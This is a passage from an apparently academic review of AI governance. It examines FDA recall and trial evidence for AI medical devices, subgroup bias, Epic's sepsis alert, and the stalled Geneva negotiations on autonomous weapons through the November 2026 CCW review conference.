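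The review's literature search ended before the EU changed the AI Act in 2026. Wery (2026) lists removing double regulation among the aims of the change in *IA : que prévoit l'accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?*. The European Parliament is still considering a wider reform of device law, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025. Parliament's public health committee kept most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

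Device makers have good reason to want one set of rules, since documenting the same risk in two formats doesn't make a product safer. But if simplification eventually leaves AI devices under device law alone, Europe will have gone back to treating their risks more narrowly, as a matter of reliability, unless legislators move the checks for bias and fundamental rights into that law.

Windecker and colleagues point out that the EU has no public list of AI devices comparable to the FDA's. Researchers studying how such devices perform after approval therefore depend largely on American records.

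### What makers recall

A recall can mean taking a product back or correcting it, and for software the correction may be an update. Makers start most recalls themselves. They must tell the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily, and the FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

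Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 devices (6.3 per cent) in 182 recall events. Wrong diagnoses or measurements caused 109 of these events, and delays or loss of function caused another 44. Seventy-nine events (43 per cent) happened within a year of clearance, which Lee and colleagues describe as about double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

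The 43 per cent is a share of recall events, and one device can account for many of them. Recalled devices averaged three events each, so the figure does not mean that nearly half of them failed in their first year. Of all the devices, 3.4 per cent had a recall within a year and 8.2 per cent within five. The comparison with other devices is also doubtful, because so many AI devices are new. A device that the FDA cleared in early 2024 could only have had an early recall by that November. As the devices age, later recalls will lower the 43 per cent, even if nothing about the devices changes.

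Lee and colleagues also found that devices whose public summaries reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall compared with devices whose summaries did (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. Devices from publicly listed companies had 5.9 times the odds of those from private companies. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors push listed companies to launch too soon. Another possible explanation is that large listed companies sell far more units, so someone is more likely to find a fault, and that many of their products are scanners and other machines with moving parts.

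### How much clinical testing seems to help

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had described. Makers had recalled 43 of them, including 12.1 per cent of the devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1 per cent of those that were software alone.

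The table shows recalls by whether the public documents reported a clinical study. The last column gives Ren and colleagues' estimates for one typical product, a radiology device with both hardware and software and no reported safety problems.

| Clinical study | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled | Modelled risk within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Documents say there was none | 218 | 17 | 7.8% | 4.9% |
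| Documents don't say | 180 | 13 | 7.2% | 5.4% |

In the raw figures, makers recalled devices without a study three times as often as devices with one. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap, but the modelled risk of recall is only about a third higher for devices without a study.

Ren and colleagues drew their main conclusion from the last row. They estimate a hazard ratio of 1.39 for devices whose documents don't say whether there was a study, meaning that at any given time makers recalled these devices at 1.39 times the rate of similar devices with a study. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the true rate could be anywhere from 16 per cent lower to about three and a half times as high.

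The estimate is smaller partly because the model accounts for hardware. Even if clinical studies had no effect, makers would recall devices without a study more often if half of them contained hardware, compared with a fifth of the devices with one. At the recall rates above, they would recall 7.1 per cent of the first group and 4.1 per cent of the second. Someone who looked only at those totals would think that studies prevented recalls. Lee and colleagues did not account for hardware, so their odds ratio of 2.8 may be too high.

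The small number of recalls makes the estimate uncertain. The model included more than 30 characteristics, but there were only 43 recalled devices, and only 13 of them had documents that didn't mention a study. With so little data, a coincidence can easily look like a cause. Ren and colleagues guarded against this with a method that pulls every estimate towards "no effect" unless the data strongly support an effect, which is sensible but also shrinks real effects.

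The paper then reported a characteristic as raising the risk of recall if the model gave at least an 80 per cent probability that it did. An ordinary 95 per cent interval lies entirely above 1 only if that probability is at least 97.5 per cent. An 80 per cent rule is reasonable for deciding what to investigate next, but weak support for calling missing study information "one of the most significant factors" behind recalls.

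The adjusted figure could also be too low, because the model controlled for safety problems that users and manufacturers had reported. If skipping clinical testing leaves more faults for doctors to discover, and those faults lead to recalls, then controlling for them removes part of the effect the model is meant to measure. Untested devices probably do have more recalls, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

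The most common problem among recalled devices involved how people used them and appeared in the reports on 12 of the 43. A test on stored scans can't reveal that a hurried doctor misreads the display. Selbst and colleagues' warning about hiring software also applies here, because a device may pass its test but still fail in combination with its user.

#### Recalls as evidence of success

Defenders of device regulation could argue that recalls show a safeguard works, because someone noticed a fault and the maker had to tell its customers and fix it. No employer has anything similar for hiring software, so if a ranking tool has rejected qualified mothers for two years, nobody contacts them about the error.

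A recall is not necessarily a scandal, because it can protect patients, but only if someone spots the fault. The records suggest that public warnings are patchy. Of the 43 recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied, 22 had no matching report in MAUDE or in the European safety notices. Their makers may have found the faults before anyone complained, or the search by product name may have missed some reports. Recalls can also be slow. Of the 182 recall events that Lee and colleagues counted, 108 were still open when they checked, 20 of them after more than three years.

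Some errors may never appear in the records. A nurse can see when an infusion pump stops, but if software fails to mark a small tumour and the radiologist also misses it, the patient may find out years later, and her doctor will probably consider it a human mistake.

### Few trials measure patients' health

Accurate software does not necessarily improve patients' health. Software that finds more bleeds may save lives, or it may find tiny bleeds that need no treatment and lead to extra scans. Researchers can find out which by comparing patients' outcomes with and without the software.

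Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for clinical trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They took trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages and searched for publications. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had a link to a registered trial, and 12 had results published in a journal. The main measure in 28 of the trials was accuracy or another stand-in for health, and in three it was an aspect of workflow, such as speed. In the other three, it was an outcome that patients would notice, such as survival or serious complications. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and a quarter of the trials had fewer than 100 participants.

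The count of three is probably too low. None of the 34 trials took place solely in one country outside the United States, so the search seems to have missed MASAI, a large randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening in Sweden. The paper cites MASAI elsewhere, and the software used in that trial, Transpara, has FDA clearance. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed unregistered studies and tests that companies did not disclose. They also did not compare the products with devices without AI, which often reach the market with little evidence too. Some of the 1,357 products hardly need such a trial. For software that only measures kidney volume, checking the measurement may be enough.

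Even if the true number were ten times as high, however, it would be about 2 per cent.

Regulators know more than the public does. A public summary may leave out studies that the company sent to the FDA, and the agency also receives reports from manufacturers after devices are sold. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that missing publications don't prove poor oversight. An FDA reviewer has at least examined the file, whereas in New York an employer's silence may mean that no official has looked at its software at all. But a hospital can't use data that only the FDA has seen to choose the better of two products, and independent researchers can't check whether the reviewer was right.

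The same agency asks for much more when the product is a drug. A company must normally carry out large trials in people before it can sell a new drug. Drug regulation also concentrates on whether a product is safe and works, so a reliability framing is compatible with requiring trials. The lack of trials for AI devices results from a legal decision to accept equivalence as proof, and from financial incentives. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that start-ups' investors reward clearance more than proof of benefit, and that insurers pay for cleared devices whether or not there is evidence that patients do better.

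They propose evidence in three stages. Before clearance, a company would test its device on stored data from varied patients and report who those patients were. Around the time of clearance, it would run a study with at least 500 people in normal clinical work. After clearance, it would run a trial at several hospitals, with at least 2,000 patients, to measure health outcomes in different groups. They defend the figure of 500 by noting that most existing trials are smaller, but that doesn't explain why 500 is the right number. They recognise that a company may have replaced its software by the time a long trial ends. Change plans agreed in advance might help, if regulators could say which updates were small enough for the old results to remain valid.

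### Race, sex, age and income

A device's average accuracy can hide poor performance for some patients. Suppose a company tests the brain scan software on 1,000 patients with bleeding, 900 from one ethnic group and 100 from another. If the software finds 92 per cent of bleeds in the larger group and 72 per cent in the smaller one, it finds 90 per cent overall. The company could truthfully advertise 90 per cent accuracy, although patients in the smaller group would be more than three times as likely to have a bleed missed.

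The public records rarely let anyone check for this. Muralidharan and colleagues read the approval documents of 692 AI devices and found information on race or ethnicity in 25 of them (3.6 per cent) and on income or other social circumstances in six (0.9 per cent). Only 134 documents gave the age of the people the device was for. Windecker and colleagues found that of 505 devices with a reported clinical study, 29 per cent had separate information for men and women, and 23 per cent had it for different ages.

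Trials have similar gaps. Of the 34 that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, nine reported any results by subgroup. Three of these covered race or ethnicity, and none covered language. Many trials also excluded people whom doctors will later treat with the device. For instance, 42 per cent of the heart device trials excluded pregnant women. There can be good medical reasons for this, but an emergency doctor may have to use the device on a pregnant patient without knowing how well it works.

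None of these figures shows that a device performs worse for any group. A company may have tested for differences without publishing the results. Race may also matter little for some products, but assuming so without checking would be reckless.

Regulators could make equal performance part of reliability, since a specification does not have to be an average. The FDA could require a device to find 90 per cent of bleeds in every large group of patients, and the device in the example above would then fail. Pulse oximeters offer a precedent, though they are not AI. These clips estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger, and they tend to read too high in people with darker skin. The FDA has drafted guidance that would have makers test them on people with a wider range of skin tones, but Taylor reports that completing it is only a second-tier priority.

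Chen (2026) says in *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* that the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI covers reducing bias. In a notice quoted by TechNation about the December 2024 version of its advice on change plans, the FDA affirmed that digital health technologies should meet the needs of diverse populations. But the agency has since replaced that version, and guidance does not bind companies the way a regulation does.

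Testing each group separately would remove a large part of the problem. It would need more patients, since results for small groups are unreliable, as they were in the hiring audits. Someone would also have to decide how much inequality to accept. For example, an old device might find 80 per cent of bleeds in both groups, while a new one finds 92 per cent in the first and 84 per cent in the second. The new device is better for both groups, but it introduces a gap between them. Engineers can measure the gap, but they have no technical basis for deciding whether it is acceptable.

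Some unfairness would remain even if a device were perfectly accurate for everyone. Faheem and colleagues describe research by Obermeyer and colleagues on an algorithm that helped to decide which patients should get extra care. The algorithm used the predicted cost of a patient's treatment as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Because the American health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm gave Black patients lower priority. It predicted cost well, so it would have passed a test against its specification, even though the choice to predict cost was what made it unjust. Income can also lead to unfairness if a device works equally well for rich and poor patients but only the rich can afford the treatment that should follow.

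### A sepsis alarm outside the system

Device law protects patients only from products that legally count as devices. Since 2016, US law has excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions, as long as clinicians can review the reasons for its recommendations and do not have to rely mainly on it. The boundary is hard to draw, and much hospital AI falls near it.

Epic, whose electronic record systems are common in American hospitals, offered its customers a model that warned when a patient might be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, which did not have FDA clearance. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of it on their own hospital's patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues report that the model missed 67 per cent of the patients who had sepsis. It raised an alarm for 18 per cent of all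 the hospital's patients, and only about one alarm in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

It was unclear whether the FDA should have been involved. In 2022 the agency issued guidance indicating that software that warns of an urgent condition such as sepsis would normally be a medical device. By then hospitals had been relying on Epic's sepsis model for years. Epic has since revised the model.

As Raji and colleagues would expect, a basic check against past patients' records was enough to expose the problem. The failure lay in the law's coverage, not in the reliability framing. The result comes from one hospital system, and a model can perform better or worse elsewhere, so every hospital has good reason to run such a check.

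Widening the definition of a device would cover more products of this kind, including models that hospitals build themselves and adjust often, but many hospitals could not afford to apply to the FDA each time. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the agency, has argued that Congress should create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, rather than regulate them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents device makers and AI developers among others, wants the FDA to keep software that doesn't meet the legal definition out of its plans for generative AI. Companies that want to avoid regulation therefore have an incentive, as employers in New York do, to describe their software as playing a smaller part in the decision.

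### Patients and ethical requirements

Patients have some influence over the rules. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments on the FDA's discussion paper about generative AI, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that some came from patients. Patients have much less say over individual products. A 510(k) application involves only the maker and the FDA, which decides whether the new device is equivalent to an older one. The review does not cover whether patients would want software to do the job at all. Clearance in itself also does not oblige a hospital to tell a patient that software has examined her scan.

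Research ethics boards don't fill this gap, because they protect research participants, not the patients doctors later use a device on. A company can often test its software on stored scans, with names removed, without asking the patients who were scanned. The device can therefore move from development to routine use without anyone asking a patient for permission.

Faheem and colleagues want regulators to build the principles of medical ethics into device approval: respect for patients' autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. They explain which principle each existing requirement serves. A quality management system, for example, protects patients from harm, and in their view it also supports autonomy because it leads to clear instructions and so to informed decisions.

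A company could, however, accept all of this without changing anything. If quality management already serves autonomy, a maker with good quality management has already respected its patients' autonomy, even if no patient knew about the software. All but one of the article's authors are affiliated only with NeuroCare.AI, a medical AI company, which would find this reading convenient. But the article also recommends auditing software for biased results, which would require real work.

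The staged proposal by Abulibdeh and colleagues would do more for justice, though it hardly uses the vocabulary of moral philosophy. It would make companies report whom they had tested and measure health outcomes in different groups. Regulators could go further and turn the moral principle into a product requirement by refusing or withdrawing clearance for a device that performed below a stated level in any of those groups. Choosing that level would still be an ethical decision, and under present arrangements the FDA and the companies would make it largely without the patients concerned.

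## The negotiating record on autonomous weapons

No outside regulator decides whether an army may use a weapon that picks its own targets, whereas a company that sells brain scan software has to convince the FDA. States approve their own weapons, and the only international rules they face are ones that states have made together. Since 2014 they have debated in Geneva whether autonomous weapons need new rules. States and campaigners there have made arguments about the legal compliance, technical reliability and ethics of these weapons, and each kind of argument leads to a different safeguard.

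The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by the states' expert group, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. A person may still decide beforehand what kind of target the system should look for.

Suppose an army launches a drone that circles above a ten-kilometre square for two hours and attacks any tank it recognises. An officer chose the area and the type of target, but nobody chose the particular tank or knew when the attack would come. *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), by the British disarmament group Article 36, traces the legal and ethical problems to this gap in the user's knowledge.

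### Consensus in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members can add protocols that ban or restrict particular weapons, usually because they cause unnecessary suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. By custom, a decision passes only if no member objects. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports criticism that this gives every state a veto. The members adopted their most recent protocol, on explosives left behind after wars, in 2003.

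A treaty binds only the states that join it, so a ban that Russia and the United States reject would not bind two of the most powerful armies. Diplomats therefore have a good reason to seek consensus on wording that both countries can accept, even if it takes years.

In 2016 the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which consists of national delegations, not independent scientists. In 2023 they instructed the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). An instrument could be a binding protocol or a set of voluntary guidelines, so states that disagreed about the result could work on the same document. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, collected the wording in a "rolling text", which he revised as the talks went on.

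### Lawyers who review weapons

The compliance argument is that the existing laws of war are enough if states obey them. Those laws require armies to distinguish between soldiers and civilians, to avoid attacks that would cause civilian harm out of proportion to their military advantage, and to take precautions to reduce that harm. According to Jurist, Russia argued at the November 2026 conference that these laws already govern autonomous technologies.

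The safeguard associated with this argument is the weapons review, in which a state checks whether it can use a new weapon within the laws of war. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from which the disarmament group takes its name, requires states that have joined the protocol to conduct these reviews. The United States has not joined, but the Pentagon has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s.

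Military lawyers reviewing the drone in the example would first ask whether any treaty bans it outright. They would then ask whether it inherently causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at military targets and limit its effects. If tests showed that it sometimes mistook tractors for tanks, the lawyers could reject it or allow it only in places without farms. The commander who launches it must then judge whether the particular attack is lawful.

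This approach has advantages. The laws of war already apply to every weapon, including those not yet invented. A new treaty would take years, and engineers might design around its definitions. A broad ban could outlaw useful defences, such as the automatic guns that protect ships from missiles faster than a sailor could react. A review can stop a bad weapon before anyone uses it, which New York's bias audits can't do for hiring software.

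The best objection is that a review assesses a weapon in general, but whether an attack is legal depends on the circumstances at the time. The officer in the example might launch the drone at noon, when the area is empty. At half past one it finds a tank, but by then a column of refugees is passing. A soldier on the spot could see that the attack had become unlawful. The drone might recognise the refugees as people, but it would also have to weigh their lives against the value of destroying one tank. The officer made that judgement at noon, when the area was empty.

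Reviews are also hard for outsiders to check, because each state reviews its own weapons and usually keeps the result secret. Only a minority of countries are known to have formal review procedures. The 2025 draft encourages states to exchange practices voluntarily, "bearing in mind national security considerations" and commercial secrets. If a state publishes nothing about a weapon, other countries can't tell whether its lawyers approved it, objected and were overruled, or never saw it. This is close to null compliance, except that there is no equivalent of a city department or state comptroller with the power to demand the records.

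Government lawyers may also face pressure to approve a weapon that their generals want. In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, O'Connell describes one side of the debate as believing that security depends on having the latest weapons, and that norms that get in the way need to be reinterpreted or changed. O'Connell contrasts this with the view that legal principles derive from moral ones and are not open to such revision. A reviewer who held the first view could follow the whole procedure and still approve almost any weapon.

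The laws of war cover only armed conflict, so a review under them would not consider the use of autonomous weapons at protests. Human Rights Watch also worries about this use, because the weapons would struggle to tell peaceful demonstrators from violent ones and might frighten people into staying at home.

### Testing for failure

Some failures have little to do with anyone's willingness to obey the law. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A British inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and that its crews had been trained to react quickly and trust it. A legal review of the Patriot would probably have found nothing wrong with it, since a missile that hits aircraft accurately is a lawful weapon.

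The United States has a detailed policy for preventing such failures, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The revised version requires developers to check a weapon's hardware and software rigorously and test it in realistic conditions, including against enemies who adapt and try to deceive it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator what to do. Its design must minimise the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. Significant changes to the software require new tests.

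Under these rules, the drone's makers would have to show that it leaves the square alone after two hours and that an enemy can't easily trick it into attacking a bus. Senior officials would have to approve it both before development and before soldiers receive it. The directive exempts some weapons from this senior review, including certain defensive ones that people supervise, and the deputy defense secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

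The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each attack. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, so a well-tested drone might need very little human judgment after launch.

Testing catches faults that lawyers can't see, and it protects an army's own soldiers as well as civilians, so commanders have a selfish reason to take it seriously. An army can do it without other countries' agreement. Testing can also improve as weapons do. An army might learn from a failed trial that its drone misreads tanks under snow, then fix the software or keep the drone out of winter fighting.

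It is very difficult to prove by testing that serious errors are rare. If a weapon makes a fatal mistake with probability *p* in each attack, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that *p* is below one in 1,000, testers need enough trials to make this chance less than 5 per cent when *p* is one in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 trials without a fatal mistake. The result also holds only for conditions like those in the trials, and an enemy can change them by painting tanks to look like ambulances or parking tanks among real ambulances.

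The Pentagon's directive sets no maximum error rate, so officials decide when a weapon is good enough. Device makers have to satisfy an outside agency, but the Pentagon buys the weapons, tests them and decides whether they pass. It can also rewrite the directive, which would change one of the limits in its agreement with OpenAI.

### Would accurate machines spare civilians?

The hardest argument for opponents of autonomous weapons to answer is that the machines might kill fewer innocent people than soldiers do, a possibility the roboticist Ronald Arkin has long defended. A frightened soldier who sees a figure approaching in the dark may shoot because waiting could cost him his life. A robot can wait, and it doesn't seek revenge for a dead friend. In 2018 the United States gave the expert group a paper on the humanitarian benefits of autonomy, which suggested that it could make commanders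 more aware of nearby civilians and make munitions less dangerous after a battle.

If this is right, a prohibition could increase civilian deaths. Pointing out that machines make mistakes is not an adequate answer, because they might still make fewer than tired and angry people.

One better answer is that cheap weapons that risk no pilot's life may lead to more attacks, so total harm could rise even if each attack is more accurate. With invented numbers, suppose an army makes 100 attacks with crewed aircraft and 10 per cent of them kill civilians. It then buys autonomous drones that kill civilians in only 4 per cent of attacks, but it makes 400 attacks. The number of attacks that kill civilians rises from 10 to 16.

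Another answer is that an army may be able to keep a human in control and still use software that spots civilians, by having the software warn the operator instead of deciding alone. The fair comparison is then between an autonomous weapon and an operator with the same software. This answer is weaker when the enemy jams the radio link between drone and operator, and jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy.

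Recognising a target is also only part of the task. The law protects a man in uniform who is surrendering or badly wounded, but not one who is merely too far from his rifle to use it. Whether software can judge such situations is an empirical question. Armies have used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza and Iran, but without records of who died in each attack, outsiders can't test the claim that the weapons' accuracy has spared anyone.

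### Dignity and public conscience

The ethical argument would apply even to a weapon that performed perfectly in tests, because its defenders think a person should make any decision to kill another person. Kahn (2022) calls the resulting position "Prohibitionism" and quotes a well-known statement of it by the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that human morality, dignity, justice and law all rule out letting an automated system take a life. Kahn sees much in its favour, since it starts from intuitive premises and has clear implications for policy.

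*Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), an article on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains one version of the argument, which comes from Immanuel Kant's idea that nobody should treat human beings as mere objects. A soldier aiming at an enemy can at least recognise him as a person and may decide not to fire, whereas a drone that hunts for soldiers matches shapes and movements to a description. On this view, using the drone to kill a man wrongs him, even if he is a lawful target and a human sniper would have shot him a minute later.

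This moral claim is usually connected to law through the Martens Clause, which the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed at a peace conference in 1899. In cases that no treaty covers, the clause protects civilians and soldiers under established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch has argued that autonomous weapons violate both humanity and public conscience, and that states should therefore ban them. Campaigners often cite polls as evidence of public conscience. Løvold reports one in which 94 per cent of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons, though the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, helped produce the poll.

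Lawyers disagree about whether the Martens Clause is an independent source of law or only a reminder that existing customary law still applies where a treaty does not cover a case. In 1996 the International Court of Justice described the clause as an effective way of dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but did not conclude that using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in every circumstance. Since the clause did not settle the legality of nuclear weapons, it is unlikely to settle that of autonomous drones. The public conscience the clause invokes may also be less firm than the polls suggest, since the survey experiments described earlier found that Americans' opposition depended heavily on how error-prone they thought the weapons were.

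#### What meaningful human control would require

The safeguard that follows from the ethical argument is a prohibition. The usual test for what it should cover is *meaningful human control*, which requires people to keep real judgement over the use of force. The group Article 36 popularised the phrase in 2013. In practice, a commander would need to understand the weapon and the place well enough to foresee what it will hit, and to limit how long and how widely it searches. Someone would also have to be able to stop it. The drone in the example might fail this test over a district full of villages but pass if it searched an empty battlefield for ten minutes.

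The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has turned these ideas into a legal proposal. Since 2021 it has recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects users can't adequately predict, banning those that target people, and strictly limiting the rest. The first ban is about reliability, and the second is mainly ethical. ICRC (2026), a working paper from August, lists what a binding agreement should contain. *Autonomous weapons* (ICRC, 2026), published during the November conference, urges states to act at once to preserve meaningful human control.

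One practical advantage of banning autonomous weapons from targeting people is that inspectors and arms dealers would not have to measure how well a machine distinguishes civilians from fighters, because it would not be allowed to attack either. Governments would still argue about borderline cases, such as a drone that attacks a truck with a driver inside.

The Patriot crews show a weakness of human control, because they were present and could have intervened. A rule that only requires a person at the controls may do little if that person has seconds to act and has learned to trust the machine. Article 36 therefore supported wording in the July 2024 draft that counted weapons as autonomous even if they needed some "nominal" human input.

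A deeper objection to the dignity argument is that existing weapons also kill without regard for the individual. Artillery crews kill people they never see, and landmines don't distinguish between people at all. A shell fired at a map coordinate doesn't obviously show a soldier more respect than a drone that has at least identified him as a soldier. Sharkey (2018) concludes that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several ways, but that other weapons do too, and advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone. One reply is that the gunner still decides to fire at that place and moment, and bears the guilt if the decision was wrong.

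That reply doesn't deal with the hardest case, in which an autonomous weapon would save civilians. Anyone who wants to ban such a weapon has to explain why a soldier's claim to have a human decide whether he dies outweighs a civilian's claim not to die. Kahn would instead allow autonomous weapons only if they act as a responsible soldier would. This gives dignity a place in the rules, but it also turns dignity back into a standard that good enough engineering could meet.

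### Which argument should campaigners lead with?

Campaigners have disagreed among themselves about this problem. For years their most prominent argument was that autonomous weapons could not distinguish civilians from soldiers and were therefore already unlawful. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Rosert and Sauer argued that this was the wrong emphasis. Both support a ban and thought the machines of the time could not make the distinction. But the argument would no longer hold once machines could, and opponents of a ban were already saying so.

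Rosert and Sauer also objected to the argument on moral grounds. If the problem with autonomous weapons is that they kill civilians, then using them to kill only soldiers must be acceptable. They rejected this conclusion because soldiers have dignity too. They feared that a campaign about civilians would lead only to restrictions, such as limiting the weapons to the sea or to designated "kill boxes" where few civilians go.

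According to Rosert and Sauer, campaigners against autonomous weapons took their argument from earlier successful campaigns. The campaign against landmines had presented mines as weapons that can't tell a soldier from a child, and the campaign against cluster bombs borrowed the comparison. The argument is weaker against autonomous weapons because software, unlike a mine, can learn to recognise people.

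Rosert and Sauer answered several objections to putting dignity first. To the complaint that dignity is too vague, they replied that "civilian" and "proportionality" are also vague, yet the laws of war depend on both. Another objection is that it makes no difference to the dead whether a machine or a human killed them. Rosert and Sauer thought it mattered to the dying person, whom the machine reduces to a data point. They thought it mattered even more to the society that sends the machine, because killing may become too easy when nobody there has to live with having killed.

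This last argument is persuasive about the danger, but like the argument about civilians, it depends on consequences, so evidence could support or weaken it. For instance, drone pilots already kill from thousands of kilometres away, and researchers could study whether their countries have become more willing to use force.

Rosert and Sauer also expected the dignity argument to win over the public, whose reaction they considered visceral rather than legal. Later survey experiments count against this prediction, at least in the United States. Their advice is still a good guide to which argument will remain valid when the technology works. Anthropic's objection to autonomous warfare has the weakness they identified because it was mainly about reliability.

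### How the ethical wording fared

The forum may have influenced the choice of argument. Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, raised the dignity objection in 2013, when states were discussing these weapons in the Human Rights Council. The discussion then moved to the CCW, which deals with the laws of war. In August 2018 the expert group listed ten possible guiding principles. The group wrote in its report that ethical perspectives should guide its work, but Rosert and Sauer counted five legal principles and none that mentioned dignity.

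The 2024 drafts came closest to what advocates of human control wanted. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the 8 November version would have prohibited the use of weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The wording did not mention morality, and "context-appropriate" was open to interpretation. But it would have prohibited the use of a weapon without such control, however accurate the weapon was.

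The draft of 18 December 2025 no longer contained that prohibition. In its place was a statement that human judgement and control is "needed to ensure" that the weapons comply with international law, and that states "should" provide it. This weakens the requirement for human control and also changes the reason for it. Human control matters in itself in the ethical argument, but the draft makes it a means of complying with the law. A government could therefore claim that a machine able to comply without human help needs less human control.

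Acheson (2026), who attended the consultation at which the chair explained his changes to the draft, lists "detangling legal and ethical obligations" among them in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. The resulting paragraph requires a human to assess the legal obligations but gives ethical considerations only "due regard". This is the draft's only explicit reference to ethics. The draft does not mention "dignity" or "meaningful human control", and it includes the Martens Clause only as a general principle, without attaching a specific ban to it.

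The December draft recommends limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objects", which, taken literally, would exclude people and so protect soldiers as well as civilians. However, the recommendation's stated purpose is to reduce harm to civilians, and it would not be binding. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international coalition of campaign groups, complained in August that states had still not dealt with weapons that target people.

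The draft also became weaker on reliability. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objects to the deletion of a passage that called for the weapons' effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". The draft still prohibits weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. But it only recommends testing and legal reviews, even though many states already have a duty to carry out such reviews. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asks states to make the whole section containing these recommendations binding.

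Diplomats therefore removed more than ethics, and the restatement of existing law survived best. Any state that opposes new obligations would want this result, whether the obligations came from moral philosophers or from engineers. The drafts alone do not show which states asked for which deletions.

The wording changed again in the final session. A UN transcript records that Greece accepted "control and human judgment" in place of the earlier formula because the text made clear that humans would exercise the control. In another UN transcript, the chair later reported that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. A third UN transcript shows that Türkiye had agreed to join only on the understanding that the elements did not create new legal obligations.

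Supporters of a treaty decided to accept the outcome. Human Rights Watch regretted in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress in the talks, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations. More than 70 states had by then endorsed the group's draft as a starting point, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research.

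### The Seventh Review Conference

CCW members' next chance to authorise a treaty was their Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Political support looked strong. Ethik und Militär's *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems* recounts that in 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross jointly called the targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that we must not cross" and asked states to finish a treaty by 2026. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution urging the CCW to begin negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained.

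Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had drafted a mandate under which states would negotiate for 15 days in each of the next two years and complete a draft protocol by 2028. A group of seven countries wanted a faster schedule, with 25 days of talks and a draft in 2027.

The conference ran past its deadline and ended in the early hours of 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Jurist, the expert group will draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The United States argued for voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and claimed that existing law is sufficient. Because the conference decides by consensus in practice, their opposition was enough to block the mandate.

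Campaigners had counted a large majority of the active participants on their side. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives their total at the conference's halfway point, though Jurist describes these 98 as states "supporting or open to" a binding instrument, which is a looser category. The 163 votes in October are no better as a measure of support for a treaty, because that resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument" without specifying that it should be binding, so a country that preferred guidelines could still vote for it.

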